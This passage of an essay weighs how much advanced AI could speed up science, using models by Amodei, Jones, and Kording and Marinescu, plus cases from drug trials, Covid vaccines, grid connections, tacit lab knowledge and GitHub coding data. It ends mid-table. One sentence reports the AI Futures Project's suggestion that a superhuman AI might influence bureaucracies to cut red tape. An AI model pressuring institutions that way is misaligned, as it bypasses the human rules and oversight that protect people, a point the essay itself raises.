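If a general system did find the connections that specialists miss, people would still have to test them, and a laboratory can run only so many tests in a year. How much faster research would go therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests asking about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much faster something improves when we add intelligence and change nothing else. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and research could likewise be short of something other than intelligence.

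### Amodei's five factors

Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't believe that such a system would transform the world within days, or that it would add very little. He lists five factors that would limit it:

1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
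2. The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
3. Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measuring them grow until prediction becomes impossible.
4. Constraints from people. Laws, habits and governments can hold back things that would work technically.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and a computer must use a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases.

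The third factor is a stricter limit than it may sound. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000.

The first factor matters most for testing new connections in biology. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes two weeks of planning and analysis and four weeks of growing cells, for a total of 60 weeks. A system that did all the planning and analysis instantly would still need 40 weeks, because the cells would take just as long to grow.

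### Ways round the limits

Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence severely at first but less over time, because intelligence can find ways around some of them, though not around physical laws. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build a bigger accelerator to get missing data. A general system could also design more specialised tools like AlphaFold.

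In the cell project, better-chosen experiments might reduce the ten rounds to five. The project would then take 20 weeks, even though the cells grow no faster. But some rounds would remain, since nobody can work out every result by logic alone.

Better ideas can also make a test smaller. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. A common rule of thumb is that each of a trial's two groups needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. However, even the strong drug needs a five-year trial if researchers want to measure five-year survival.

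### Why Amodei expects biology to go ten times faster

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. His forecast relies on the hope that existing knowledge can be recombined, because he thinks hundreds of these discoveries could be made by scientists who are smarter and "better at making connections" across what biologists already know.

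He gives several reasons. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and many came from small projects that few people thought promising. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment would still take time.

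These reasons are suggestive, but each can be explained another way. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better students, which makes a second more likely. And people may have failed to make a connection because they lacked the evidence for it. Amodei's main example is CRISPR, which he says was known from the 1980s, though it took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it for gene editing. But in 1987 researchers had seen only unexplained repeats in bacterial DNA. In 2005 several groups, including Francisco Mojica's in Spain, reported that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could discover only once databases held enough viral sequences. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria, and another in 2012 showed that scientists could aim its cutting protein at DNA of their choice. A cleverer reader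 might have saved some of those 25 years, but not all of them.

The forecast also depends on how different kinds of progress combine. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and start coming ten times as often, while everything else continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, progress is 5.5 times as fast. If each has to wait for the other, it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Amodei gets the full factor of ten by assuming that most other progress follows from the major discoveries.

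### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones built his 2025 model to address this problem of combination. He treats research as many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. Either people or machines perform each task, and "machines" includes microscopes and ordinary computers as well as AI. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and a number θ (theta) that describes how badly a weak task holds back the rest.

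If r is the output of a task, the rate of progress is proportional to:

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Changing θ changes the kind of average. The table shows what happens when one of two equally important tasks improves from 1 to 100 and the other stays at 1.

| θ | Kind of average | Rate of progress (was 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 |
| −∞ | The smaller of the two | 1 |

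Average speed over equal distances is the harmonic mean of the speeds, so a driver who covers half the distance at 50 kilometres an hour and the other half instantly averages only 100 kilometres an hour.

Jones argues that θ is about −1 in a typical field. His main evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields from how a team's results depend on its individual members. θ was below zero in every field, with a median near −1. The study measured differences between people, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation, though Jones thinks the same principle holds.

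He adds a simpler argument from economics, his own subject. A computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate. Progress in economics is hard to measure, but nobody would claim it has sped up a millionfold.

### What unlimited intelligence would buy

Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it wherever it does most good. If some tasks become free, the laboratory gains in two ways. Those tasks no longer hold up the others, and the money they used to cost can go to the tasks that remain. When θ is −1, the two gains are equal. If the free tasks used to take a share s of spending, the result is:

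speed-up = 1/(1 − s) × 1/(1 − s) = 1/(1 − s)²

In the United States and other rich countries, about two-thirds of research spending goes on people, and the remaining third pays for machines, materials and buildings. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would go 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't replace a telescope or a building. If only half of that third became infinitely productive, research would go 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as fast.

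Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The middle column below uses Jones's formula for infinitely productive machines. The last column applies it to a laboratory that still must pay for half of its equipment, materials and buildings. Jones works out this case only for the first row.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Maximum speed-up if all machine tasks are free | Maximum speed-up if half still cost the same |
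|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 |

The figure of 225 falls to 18 once the laboratory has to pay for ordinary equipment. Even 18 assumes that AI is infinitely good at everything it does. If AI took over every human task but was only as productive as today's research machines, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, assuming those machines already do half the tasks for a third of the money. If AI did the work at the same cost as people, there would be no gain.

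Jones finds that a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however clever it is. The machines must become roughly 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of the tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it takes over 80%. Amodei might accept this, since the "virtual biologist" he imagines does nearly everything a biologist does. But he allows for it to work by telling people which experiments to run, and those people would still be doing human tasks. Much of the difference between his forecast and a gloomier one depends on how much laboratory work a system on a computer could take over.

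The cap varies by field. Almost every task in pure mathematics or software design consists of thinking, so Jones's model allows an enormous speed-up there. Drug development and particle physics involve far more experiments and might speed up only modestly. AI's results so far fit this pattern, with hundreds of claimed proofs in mathematics and a handful of early laboratory findings in biology.

These figures describe only the initial jump. If each discovery makes the next one harder, the speed-up shrinks over time. Jones cites evidence that this has happened in computer chips and in the economy as a whole.

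### How much are free connections worth?

The claim about general systems concerns one kind of task, noticing how separate bodies of knowledge fit together. Nobody has measured how much researchers spend on it. Suppose it takes 10% of their spending, which would include reading outside their own field, talking to people in other departments, and time spent just thinking. If a general system did all of this perfectly and for nothing, Jones's formula would give:

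1/(1 − 0.1)² = 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23

This calculation follows directly from Jones's model, though it is not in his paper. Research would go about 23% faster, so ten years of work would take a little over eight. If the system made this task ten times as productive instead of infinitely productive, research would go about 15% faster.

The answer depends on the 10% and on θ, and both are uncertain. For other values of θ, the exponent in the formula is (θ − 1)/θ instead of 2.

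| Share of spending on finding connections | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| 30% | 2.92 | 2.04 | 1.71 |

Only the bottom row comes near the change people expect from advanced AI, and researchers probably don't spend almost a third of their money looking for connections.

A speed-up of 23% would still matter if it lasted. Jones points out that productivity growth of 1.8% a year was enough to transform living standards after 1870. At that rate, living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years. If growth sped up by the same 23%, to about 2.2% a year, they would rise about 27-fold.

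### When a connection changes the rest of the work

The 1.23 figure includes only the effort saved, on the assumption that researchers run the same experiments as before with the same chance of success. But a good connection can lead them to a different experiment. Swanson's idea about fish oil gave doctors a reason to run a trial on Raynaud's patients rather than some other trial, even though it didn't make the trial any cheaper.

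A higher success rate would bring more discoveries from the same number of tests, as in the example based on Weitzman's model. Jones acknowledges that he includes creative search "in only a simple way", as one task among others. His formula has a general multiplier that could represent such a gain, but he does not model what would raise it.

A connection can also make other tasks unnecessary. If finding connections costs nothing and those connections remove another 30% of a project's spending, 60% of the original spending is left. The speed-up is then 1/0.6², or about 2.8.

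CRISPR did something like this for gene editing. With earlier methods, scientists had to engineer a new protein for every stretch of DNA they wanted to cut. With CRISPR they only have to order a new guide RNA, which saves weeks or months on each later project.

AlphaFold removed one of the hardest tasks in structural biology, but Jones thinks it has done little by itself to speed up drug design as a whole because so many other steps remain. New tools can also create work. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall describes how computers took over key tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important ones.

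The 1.23 is therefore a fair estimate of the gain if a general system found the same connections people do, but at no cost. If it found better ones, the gain could be several times larger, but there is little evidence yet that current systems raise the success rate. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the AI's ideas were rated higher than human ideas at first, but not after researchers had carried them out.

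### Breadth of tasks and breadth of knowledge

Jones concludes that taking over many research tasks matters more than becoming extraordinarily good at a few. He means the range of tasks a system performs, which is different from knowledge of many fields, so his conclusion is not by itself an argument for general systems.

Suppose one hypothetical AI system covers ten fields but only finds connections, which saves 10% of spending in each field. Another covers only immunology, but it reads the papers, designs the experiments, operates the robots and analyses the results, which saves 60% of spending there. The first system makes all ten fields 1.23 times as fast, while the second makes immunology 6.25 times as fast and leaves the other nine unchanged.

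Knowledge of many fields becomes more valuable when we look beyond a single field. Jones suggests that bottlenecks are nested, because the economy depends on progress in many areas and the slow ones hold back the total. Health is similar, since a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease. Using the harmonic average of the ten fields, the first system multiplies overall progress by 1.23 and the second by only 1.09.

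But a separate specialist system for each field, each as useful as the one in immunology, would make all ten fields 6.25 times as fast without linking any of them. So the nested bottlenecks are a reason to want capable AI in every field, which a collection of narrow systems could provide. A single general system might cost less to develop, but that saving has nothing to do with noticing links between fields. Jones thinks AI's wide knowledge could help it overcome the burden of knowledge that limits individual researchers, but his calculations don't include that advantage.

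The share of research tasks AI can do is measurable in principle. Jones points to PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine learning papers. The work is divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best system in 2025 completed 21% of the replication work. Newer models would presumably do better. But replication starts from a finished paper, so the test leaves out the choice of what to study, which is where a connection between fields would have the most influence.

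### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs a body or equipment on site. Surgery belongs to the physical sector, even though it takes a lot of thought.

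*Intelligence saturation* argues that intelligence helps us use physical things well, but only up to a limit. Kording gives the example of a baseball player who would miss some balls even with an infinitely clever brain, because his arms can move only so fast. Similarly, researchers can't develop a new cure just by reading the literature. They also need trials on people, and the supply of trials grows slowly.

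In the model, output depends on the physical input P and the intelligence input I:

output = [w × P^ρ + (1 − w) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, neither input can fully replace the other, and output has a ceiling when P stays fixed. If ρ is above zero, enough intelligence can make up for a lack of physical input, and there is no ceiling. The table gives an example in which both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. Its first value of ρ is Kording and Marinescu's main assumption, and the second is one of their alternatives.

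| Intelligence input | Output if ρ = −0.67 | Output if ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 18.8 |
| Infinite | 2.8 | No limit |

The two columns are almost the same at first, so we would learn very little from doubling intelligence about whether a ceiling exists. At 100 times the intelligence, they differ enormously. Kording and Marinescu concede that nobody has directly measured ρ for these two sectors. They take their value from estimates of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with equipment.

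They also offer more general evidence that returns to intelligence decline. Two boys whose IQ scores were too low for a famous long-term study of gifted children in California later won Nobel Prizes. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. A survey from late 2024 found that generative AI saved American workers 1.4% of their working time on average.

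This evidence is inconclusive. IQ tests compare people with one another, so they can't show what an intelligence far outside the human range could do. The time savings figures come from a period when models were much weaker than today's and many workers hardly used them.

The more serious problem for the question of connecting fields is that the model doesn't explicitly include invention. The ceiling is proportional to the physical input and to how productive that input is, so a discovery that made equipment twice as productive would double the ceiling. The model plausibly describes what more thinking adds to existing equipment, but it is much less informative about thinking that leads to better equipment.

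### Are the limits fixed?

A reader raised a version of this objection in a comment on Kording's article. If robots are limited mainly by poor control and not poor hardware, smarter AI would improve them almost as fast as it improves software, and the physical sector would stop being slow. Kording and Marinescu put the price of an industrial robot at over $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so it halved roughly every 13 years, while the price of AI for a given task has recently halved about every six months. These figures don't rule out rapid improvement in robots, because a robot arm could become far more useful at the same price if better software let it handle glassware or repair other machines.

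Better robots would take over bench work and so raise the share of tasks that machines perform, the factor that matters most in Jones's model. They would also let a laboratory run many more experiments at once. But they wouldn't make cells divide faster, so a project in which each experiment depends on the last would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern disputes a related argument, that AI will stay weak because many problems get much harder as they grow. If each extra item in a scheduling problem doubles the computing it needs, a computer a million times as powerful can handle only about 20 more items. Gwern replies that the argument ignores the extra resources an AI could acquire and the large rewards that a small advantage sometimes brings. For instance, a company that finishes an invention a week before its rival may get the whole patent. That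 is a good reason to think a slightly smarter system could beat its competitors, but a weaker reason to expect faster progress overall, because the world gets the invention only a week sooner.

Physical laws are the only fixed limit on Amodei's list, but they often leave plenty of room for improvement. Today's chips, for example, use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. The speed of biology is harder to get round, and drugs against ageing are probably the most difficult case, because a trial that waited to see whether people lived longer would take decades. Amodei suggests that researchers most need a reliable early sign of ageing that they could measure in a person's blood after a year or two.

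To trust such a sign, researchers would have to know that it predicts lifespan and that changing it with a drug also changes lifespan. They may be able to test the first without waiting, because some studies began decades ago and kept their blood samples and medical records. A system that combined knowledge of the chemistry and the old studies might find the sign in existing data. Testing the second would still require a long trial, at least for the first drug.

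## How far do institutions and unwritten knowledge cap the gains?

A blood test that reliably measured ageing would speed up drug trials only if regulators accepted it as evidence. Amodei expects such constraints to loosen over time, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's wider effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed most of life gradually.

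### From a new method to common use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. The first is invention, when researchers develop new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. Diffusion can require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws.

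Self-driving cars show how slow innovation can be. They improve by driving and learning from the results, but their developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed, and the process took over two decades. The program AlphaZero also learned from practice, but it learned chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a simulated game does no harm.

Electricity shows how slow diffusion can be. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, and then they had to hire, train and manage workers differently.

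Caution can also be justified. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

### Do bold users set the pace?

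The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within about ten years. The paper argues that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious ones. Doctors, for example, started using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve a sepsis tool. The paper cites one survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

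In a follow-up on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that having access to a tool, or using it occasionally, isn't diffusion. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Their original essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The gap between 76% and 12% suggests that the two surveys of doctors used quite different questions, so neither settles the matter. All these figures are at least two years old.

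The argument about bold users is weaker for scientific discoveries, because even a bold drug company can't sell a medicine that regulators haven't approved, whereas a bold lawyer can start using a chatbot tonight. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, but suggests that a superhuman AI could help remove them, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat AGI as an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Many of the rules exist because mistakes harm people, and that reason still applies to a cleverer system until people have evidence that they can trust it.

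In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that slow diffusion is an excuse for what AI models still can't do. He says every job requires judgement and context that people pick up as they work, and that developers can't build all of it in beforehand. If he is right, we can infer little from the slow adoption of today's models about how fast a system that could learn on the job would spread.

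Radiology is a difficult case for Patel. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. Patel could reply that the missing skill is the ability to learn on the job, which ordinary tests don't measure.

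### One drug, from idea to patient

Drug development shows how much of the delay a better idea could remove. *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives typical figures from the point when researchers have a hypothesis, usually that changing the activity of some protein (the target) would help patients. The costs are for a single drug candidate.

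| Stage | Years | Cost ($ million) | Share that fail | Does a better idea shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 | 1 | 20% | Yes |
| Pick the most promising ones | 1.5 | 2.5 | 25% | Yes |
| Improve them | 2 | 10 | 15% | Yes |
| Test safety in animals | 1 | 5 | 31% | Hardly |
| Phase I: test safety in a few people | 1.5 | 15 | 46% | Hardly |
| Phase II: first real test of whether it works | 2.5 | 40 | 66% | Sometimes |
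| Phase III: large trial | 2.5 | 150 | 30% | Sometimes |
| Regulators' review and launch | 1.5 | 40 | 9% | No |

Drug development takes 13.5 years altogether, and about 1 project in 24 produces a medicine. Including the failures, each medicine costs about $870 million, or $1.8 billion if we add the return investors could have earned elsewhere. If AI completed the first three stages instantly, nine years would remain. Phase II and III trials might also be smaller for a drug with a large effect, though not always shorter.

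Better ideas could help more by reducing failures. Phase II tests whether the theory about a drug's target holds in patients, and two-thirds of candidates fail it. If the success rate doubled from 34% to 68%, a company would need half as many candidates in Phase II and earlier stages for each new medicine. The cost per medicine would fall from $870 million to about $580 million, so the same budget would produce about 50% more medicines, though each would still take 13.5 years.

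Some evidence suggests that better ideas raise the success rate. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval if human genetics supported the choice of target. However, drug companies already know about this link. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that molecules discovered with AI passed Phase I 80–90% of the time, much more often than usual, but passed Phase II about 40% of the time, which is close to normal. The sample was small, but this pattern would fit the view that AI has so far improved molecules more than theories of disease.

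### Covid-19 vaccines in eleven months

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best test of how fast the later stages can go when governments put speed above almost everything else. Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. The large trial began 133 days after that, and American regulators authorised the vaccine after another 144 days. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

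Most of the time saved came from doing steps at the same time. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the usual three phases into one continuous trial, regulators examined data as they arrived, and factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The trials were also fast because the virus was spreading quickly. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 volunteers and took less than four months to record the 170 infections in its final analysis. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

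Other steps went no faster. Volunteers still had to wait three or four weeks between doses, and American regulators wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second dose. The trials were at least as large as ordinary vaccine trials.

Designing the vaccine took two days out of 340, so a cleverer designer would have saved almost no time in 2020. But the design took only two days because it drew on earlier ideas. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter artificial RNA so that the immune system doesn't overreact to it, and other scientists later learned to stabilise the crucial viral protein while studying a related coronavirus, MERS. A general system that found such connections would therefore be most useful years before an emergency.

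Hussain Lalani and colleagues (2023) estimate that the American government spent $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines up to March 2022, mostly to buy doses. Merck abandoned both of its vaccine candidates, and contamination at a Baltimore factory ruined up to 15 million doses of another company's vaccine. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

It's less clear that haste reduced safety much. If a side effect affects 1 person in 50,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has only about a one in three chance of including a single case, and a slower trial of the same size would have the same chance.

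A fast trial doesn't always need billions in funding. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and reported in June that dexamethasone, a cheap old steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It saved time by collecting little information on each patient and testing several treatments at once. But it was also fast because doctors could count deaths after 28 days, which wouldn't work for a slow disease like Alzheimer's. Governments also couldn't treat every disease as an emergency, because 100 trials as large as Pfizer's would need over four million volunteers.

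### Waiting for the grid

Energy projects face different delays. A new American power plant must apply to connect to the grid. Engineers then simulate how its output would affect existing lines and decide which upgrades the plant must pay for. If one applicant drops out, the engineers may have to repeat the study for the others. Joseph Rand and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2024) report in *Queued Up* that a typical plant completed in 2023 had applied nearly five years earlier, compared with under two years for one completed in 2008. Of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018, only 19% were running by the end of 2023.

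Several bodies decide whether a new power plant can connect to the grid. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator studies the application under rules that a federal commission approves, the local utility builds the upgrades, and states and counties approve sites and new power lines. A data centre usually applies to the local utility instead. AI could make the simulations used in these studies much faster, but it can't give a county's permission. Developers proposed SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006, and construction began in 2023.

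Rules can change, though. Texas lets plants connect before the wider network has all the upgrades it needs, and reduces their output when the lines are full. That shortens the wait, but plants sometimes can't sell their power. Companies can also avoid the queue. When xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024, it ran gas turbines on site because grid supply was limited, and environmental groups objected to the pollution.

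These divided powers weaken the case for joint planning, because finding a good plan doesn't bring the authority to carry it out. A general system might work out the best sites for a vaccine factory, its power plant and the power line between them, but a county on the route could still refuse the line because most of the benefit would go elsewhere.

### What nobody has written down

A system trained on documents can connect only facts that somebody has recorded, and a lot of practical knowledge isn't in any text. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance.

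Laboratories also depend on unwritten knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing, which Western physicists failed to match for about 20 years. They succeeded only after physicists from Glasgow and Moscow worked in each other's laboratories. One trick was to put a tiny amount of grease on the thread that held up the crystal, which one of the Russians did by running the thread over his skin.

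People also leave out details because they don't realise the details matter. William Hines and colleagues (2014) describe two American laboratories that spent about a year finding out why they got different results from the same kind of breast tissue. One had stirred the tissue briskly for several hours, while the other had rocked it gently for about a day. A reader commenting on the newsletter Understanding AI writes that repeating an experiment often means flying in someone from the original laboratory. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it fits both of these cases.

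Even experts sometimes don't know what makes a process work. When American nuclear laboratories tried to make a secret material called Fogbank again after a long gap, they followed the old process and got poor results. The original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning removed. The workers who first made Fogbank never knew the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have passed this on.

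Other knowledge is easy to put into words but applies only to one place. A technician may know that a certain freezer runs warm after someone opens its door, a fact that holds only until the seal is replaced. A firm's staff know which supplier delivers late and which figures in the database are wrong. Hayek described this kind of scattered local knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI developers may have to learn it separately in each industry and, for complex tasks, in each organisation.

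Unwritten knowledge limits the search for links between fields. If the nurses who threw away the cloudy vaccine never wrote down why, a general system could read every document about chemistry, roads and clinics and still not find the connection. A collection of narrow systems wouldn't find it either. Unwritten knowledge therefore gives people on site an advantage over both kinds of AI, without favoring either kind.

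### Could machines record it?

Some of this knowledge would be easy to capture. A laboratory robot can log how fast and how long it stirs each sample. If the two laboratories with the breast tissue had used such robots, they could have compared their logs in an afternoon. A sensor could likewise record when a freezer ran warm. With access to both kinds of record, a general system might notice that samples from one freezer always gave odd results.

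But sensors measure only what someone has decided to measure. Nobody would have thought to track the Fogbank impurity before knowing that it mattered, though broad chemical tests of every batch might have picked it up. Using robots to run many slightly different versions of an experiment could also show which details matter, without anyone having to explain them.

The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that learning from experience has a fixed speed limit. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so it thinks self-driving cars took decades because AI learned inefficiently from its data. This is a good argument about driving, where a quick learner can easily get enough practice, but it's weaker for drug trials, where even a perfect learner has to wait for the patients' results.

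A system that learned on the job would also have an advantage over people, because developers could copy what it learned. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a scenario in which billions of copies merge everything they have learned. This would help greatly with general skills such as running an experiment, but what one copy learned about the quirks of its lab's freezer would be of little use to a copy working with a different freezer.

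Access to data may be harder to get than sensors. Companies guard their data from competitors, and the law restricts sharing medical records. The AI Futures Project points out that people already have a few hundred million conversations a day with ChatGPT, and these must contain much that isn't in any published text. But users may object to developers learning from their conversations. The dispute over the drafts that Mario Rodríguez Mestre uploaded to Claude shows how easily people come to suspect that developers are learning from what users share.

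### More code than software

Programming is a useful place to look for a gap between what AI produces and what people get from it. A programmer can publish software without testing it on animals or patients or waiting for a new power line, so outside obstacles should matter less than in almost any other field. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work.

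The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The tools were of three types: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three.

| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
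|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. AI tends to write wordy code, which could inflate the first row but wouldn't explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

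The study assigns the independent agents no effect on releases because they can't publish releases themselves. Leaving them out of both figures still gives a large gap, 140% against 30%. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 29% among users of Claude Code, but had roughly no effect among users of the other two products.

Developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to do more work anyway, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of about 23%. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23% is probably an upper limit on the bias. That is far too small to explain the rise in commits with AI tools, but even half of it would account for a large part of a 30% rise in releases.

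Results for users were weaker still. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. More of the new apps also failed to reach a modest audience. They may have been worse, or people may not have found them yet. Similarly, a study by Reimers and Waldfogel that the paper cites found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

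Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 from how quickly the effect of autocomplete shrinks from one stage to the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means that extra code adds little without extra human work. It corresponds to θ = −3 in Jones's model, a worse bottleneck than the −1 he considers typical. If the tasks that account for 10% of research spending became free, research would speed up by about 15% with θ = −3, compared with 23% with θ = −1. This comparison is very rough because Demirer and colleagues' model is highly simplified and describes software, not science.

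The gap may already be narrowing. Most of the data on developers end in December 2025, and current models are much more capable. The increase in commits among early users of Claude Code became much larger after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. Newer tools also do more of the work that follows writing code. Autocomplete only helps write code, while independent agents can prepare a whole pull request for a person to review.

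### Do more ideas bring more growth?

The same gap may exist across the whole economy. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity grew slowly. The usual explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. For example, sustaining the growth in transistors per computer chip takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes newer work by Teresa Fort and colleagues that challenges this. Using over four decades of data on American firms, they found that each dollar of research produces at least as many ideas as before, and that ideas help firms grow about as much as they used to. But something else has been slowing the growth of all firms. Economic Innovation Group concludes that many new ideas from AI might not bring a boom.

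That conclusion is stronger than the findings support. Suppose ideas once added 1 percentage point to a firm's yearly growth and everything else added 3, for a total of 4%. Now ideas add 2 points and everything else adds 1, so growth has fallen to 3%. Doubling the contribution of ideas again would raise growth to 5%, even if everything else still added only 1 point. Fort and colleagues also use patents to measure ideas, and many patents are worth little.

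Fort and colleagues don't identify the cause of the slowdown. The Economic Innovation Group suggests several possible causes, including slower growth in the number of workers, lobbying by large firms, and a slower spread of ideas from the most productive firms to the rest. If the slower spread of ideas matters most, AI could do a lot of good by helping ordinary firms use what the best ones already know, which wouldn't require any new connections between fields.

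## What follows for forecasts and for the risks of advanced AI?

Forecasts about AI often mix the question of when AI will be able to do something, such as run a research project, with the question of how much will change once it can. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking people to forecast the American economy under different assumptions about what AI could do by 2030. The claim that a general system would connect fields matters much more to some of these forecasts than to others.

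### Which forecasts need the cross-field claim?

| Forecast | Capability or effect? | Does it need links between fields? |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030 | Capability | No |
| AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a famous open problem in mathematics | Capability | Perhaps, but only within mathematics |
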